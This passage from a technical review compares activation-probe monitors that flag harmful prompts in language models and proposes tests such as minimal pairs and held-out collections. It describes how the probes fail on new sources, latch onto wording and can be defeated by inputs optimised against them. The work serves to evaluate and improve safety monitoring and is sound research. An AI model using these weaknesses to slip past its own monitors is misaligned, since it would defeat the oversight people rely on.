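Recall rose and false positives fell, so a lower threshold can't account for the improvement. The collapse that Wang and colleagues found is therefore partly a result of narrow training data, not an unavoidable property of probes. (The studies also differed in other ways, such as the classifier, so the training data may not explain the whole gap.)

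Fomin's results still support much of their concern. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 on familiar data and 0.912 on collections left out of training. From the hidden states alone, a classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from 89% of the time. If a collection is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, identifying it is enough to label its prompts correctly. Removing the directions that best identified the collections made the probe 1.75 percentage points worse, which suggests that they overlap with directions that carry information about attacks. Fomin tried seven corrections, and none closed the gap between familiar and left-out collections.

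The good result on AdvBench also depended on having similar prompts in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

The best threshold also varied between collections, from 0.01 to 0.73, so a threshold that suits one source can be badly wrong for another. Suppose a new source shifts every prompt's hidden state by the same vector d relative to the training data. The logits of a linear probe with weights w then all change by w·d. The ranking within that source stays the same, but the old threshold no longer fits. If all the harmful test prompts come from one source and all the harmless ones from another, the two groups' logits can shift by different amounts, which damages the ranking as well.

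David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured ranking separately from recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They also left out one collection at a time, and compared each harmful collection with the same pool of harmless prompts:

| Model | AUROC, AdvBench | AUROC, HarmBench | AdvBench caught at 1% false positives | HarmBench caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
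| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.809 | 77.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.987 | 0.891 | 60.8% | 31.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.980 | 0.851 | 21.0% | 16.8% |

The probes' ranking was nearly perfect on AdvBench, although Wang and colleagues' figures call that ranking into question. HarmBench was harder for every model. Gemma's probe missed most AdvBench prompts at a strict threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.98.

Part of the remaining weakness may come from where the probe reads the hidden state. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models whether each prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, so they could recognise harm that the probes missed. David and Fomin similarly added, after the user's message, a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, and trained the probe on the hidden state at the end of that instruction.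 Recall on HarmBench at 1% false positives rose to between 45% and 62%.

On Llama and Gemma, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the gain in ranking can't come from alarming words in the instruction. But on Llama, "A" and "B" lowered average recall at 1% false positives by 8 percentage points, while "malicious" and "benign" raised it by 20. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harm itself.

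In both Zenity studies, most of the harmless prompts are ordinary. A more relevant test for a probe trained on hard negatives would use harmless prompts that come from a new source and resemble attacks. The Iris Cyber Probe did well on such a test, CyberSecEval, where a probe that reacted only to security vocabulary could hardly have told harmful requests from harmless ones.

### SIREN

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, also trained on broad data, with 236,528 examples from seven safety collections covering both requests and responses. Their system, SIREN, works in four steps:

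1. Average the hidden states over all tokens at every layer, and do the same for another set of internal activations.
2. Train a linear probe on each layer with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. Keep the smallest set of numbers whose weights make up a chosen share of the total, usually 60–90%.
3. Multiply each layer's numbers by (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min), where f is the F1 score of that layer's probe on validation data. The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0.
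4. Train a small neural network on the numbers from all layers together.

The researchers compared SIREN with guard models built from the same language models. The scores are F1, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes and then over test data from the seven collections:

| Language model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
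| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN had the higher average every time, though the Qwen guard models did better on ToxicChat and WildGuard. But SIREN was trained on examples from all seven collections, and the guard models were not retrained on them. The collections define harm differently, so SIREN could have gained just by learning how each one labels it. Consistent with this explanation, when Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the hidden states of the 8B Llama guard model, the score rose from 77.0 to 87.1, close to the 86.3 from the ordinary Llama model.

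The test on unseen data is more relevant to Wang and colleagues' argument. It used Think, a benchmark of reasoning that three models wrote in response to harmful prompts, with human labels for unsafe content. SIREN beat the guard models on all three models' reasoning, by an average of 11.2 F1 points for the larger models, and the smallest Llama guard model did no better than chance. SIREN had never been trained on such reasoning, so a probe with broad training data can transfer to a new kind of text.

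Jiao and colleagues also applied SIREN to unfinished reasoning by averaging hidden states over the tokens written so far. SIREN detected more unsafe reasoning than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model designed for this purpose, at the end of the unsafe passage and up to 256 tokens later. However, the comparison measured only recall on unsafe reasoning, at a threshold of 0.5, so a monitor that flagged everything would have a perfect score.

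SIREN's tests don't show whether it detects harm or only alarming wording. Jiao and colleagues report no results on XSTest or other prompts chosen to sound harmful, and they didn't train a classifier on word counts from the same examples. All the reasoning in Think came from harmful prompts, so it includes no ordinary questions with alarming words. SIREN also reports neither AUROC nor calibration, so we can't tell how much of its lead on Think comes from better ranking and how much from a threshold that happens to suit the benchmark.

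### The high-stakes probe

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared a probe with word statistics on unseen data. The probe was meant to detect any conversation where the model's output could have serious consequences, which includes medical questions as well as misuse. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages and several tones and styles. The first attempts relied too heavily on telltale words, so the researchers used a word-count classifier to find and remove the examples with the most misleading words.

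GPT-4o wrote the examples in high-stakes and low-stakes pairs of similar length and tone, but often on different topics. In one pair, a coastal community asks how to stop a chemical plant from dumping waste, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. A probe could separate these two by their topic words without detecting how high the stakes are.

The researchers trained probes on layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six other datasets, including requests for harmful help, medical records, posts about mental health and conversations with software tools. The probe with attention pooling averaged an AUROC of 0.916. A classifier based on weighted word counts, trained on the same examples, did much worse on the new datasets, so the probe must have used more than the word counts this classifier could learn.

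The probe beat prompted language models with one billion parameters, which had average AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77, and roughly matched those with 8 to 12 billion. Llama 3.3 70B beat the probe when prompted to classify the text directly. The paper gives Llama's AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, both higher than the probe's. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The probe used about a million times less computation, assuming the hidden states were already available.

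McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report in a summary of the work that adding 32 labelled examples from the new datasets raised the probe's average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the baselines. The language models didn't get these examples, so this comparison favours the probe.

Results also varied widely around the average. On the mental health posts, the probe was worse than almost every language model, and the researchers don't know why. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, so the probe could score well by copying GPT-4o's judgments. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of the labels and with each other on 78%. The researchers also removed ambiguous cases from the test data, which makes every monitor look better than it would on real conversations.

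When researchers tested the probe on about 100 hand-written prompts, it made some of the errors that Wang and colleagues would predict. It flagged a message from someone who had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and wondered whether this was wrong, but it didn't flag the same message without the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the score of serious content, and mild wording such as "minor wound" could lower the score of a dangerous situation. The researchers give examples rather than error rates, so it isn't clear how common these mistakes are. The probe also consistently rated the stakes lower than GPT-4o did.

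McKenzie and colleagues add that someone who deliberately optimises inputs against a probe can defeat it, so it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

### Four tests for a harm probe

Minimal pairs directly test whether a probe responds to harm or wording. One kind of pair changes whether the request is harmful but keeps the wording as similar as possible. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" could be paired with a question about killing a person. The other kind rewords a request without changing whether it is harmful, and these pairs should include both harmful and harmless requests. People should check every rewrite, and both members of each pair should stay out of the training data.

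For a linear probe, the difference between the two logits in a pair is w·(h₁ − h₂). The constant b cancels out, so this difference doesn't depend on the threshold. Researchers can report the share of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher, which would be about 50% with random guessing. If the share is 80% across 200 pairs, the 95% interval is about 74% to 86%. Researchers can also compare the average effect of removing the harm with the average effect of changing the wording.

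Testing on unseen sources means leaving whole collections out of training, both harmless and harmful, and reporting results for each one separately. An average over AdvBench and HarmBench would hide that Fomin's probe caught 91% of one and 43% of the other. Similar collections should be left out together. The test data should also include hard negatives and texts as long as those the probe will monitor, since some probes fail only on long inputs.

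A word-count baseline needs to be trained on the same examples as the probe and tested on the same unseen data. We can learn little from a tie on familiar data, as the naive Bayes results show. If the probe clearly beats the baseline on new sources and on minimal pairs, word counts can't explain its performance, although longer patterns of phrasing still might.

Finally, researchers should report how well a probe ranks prompts separately from how well its threshold works. AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate, with that rate measured on harmless prompts from the new source, show how well the probe could do there. Recall and the false-positive rate at a threshold chosen beforehand show how it would do without adjustment. A large gap between these two sets of results means the developer needs a new threshold, which can be set using only harmless examples from the new source. A poor ranking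 requires a better probe or new training data.
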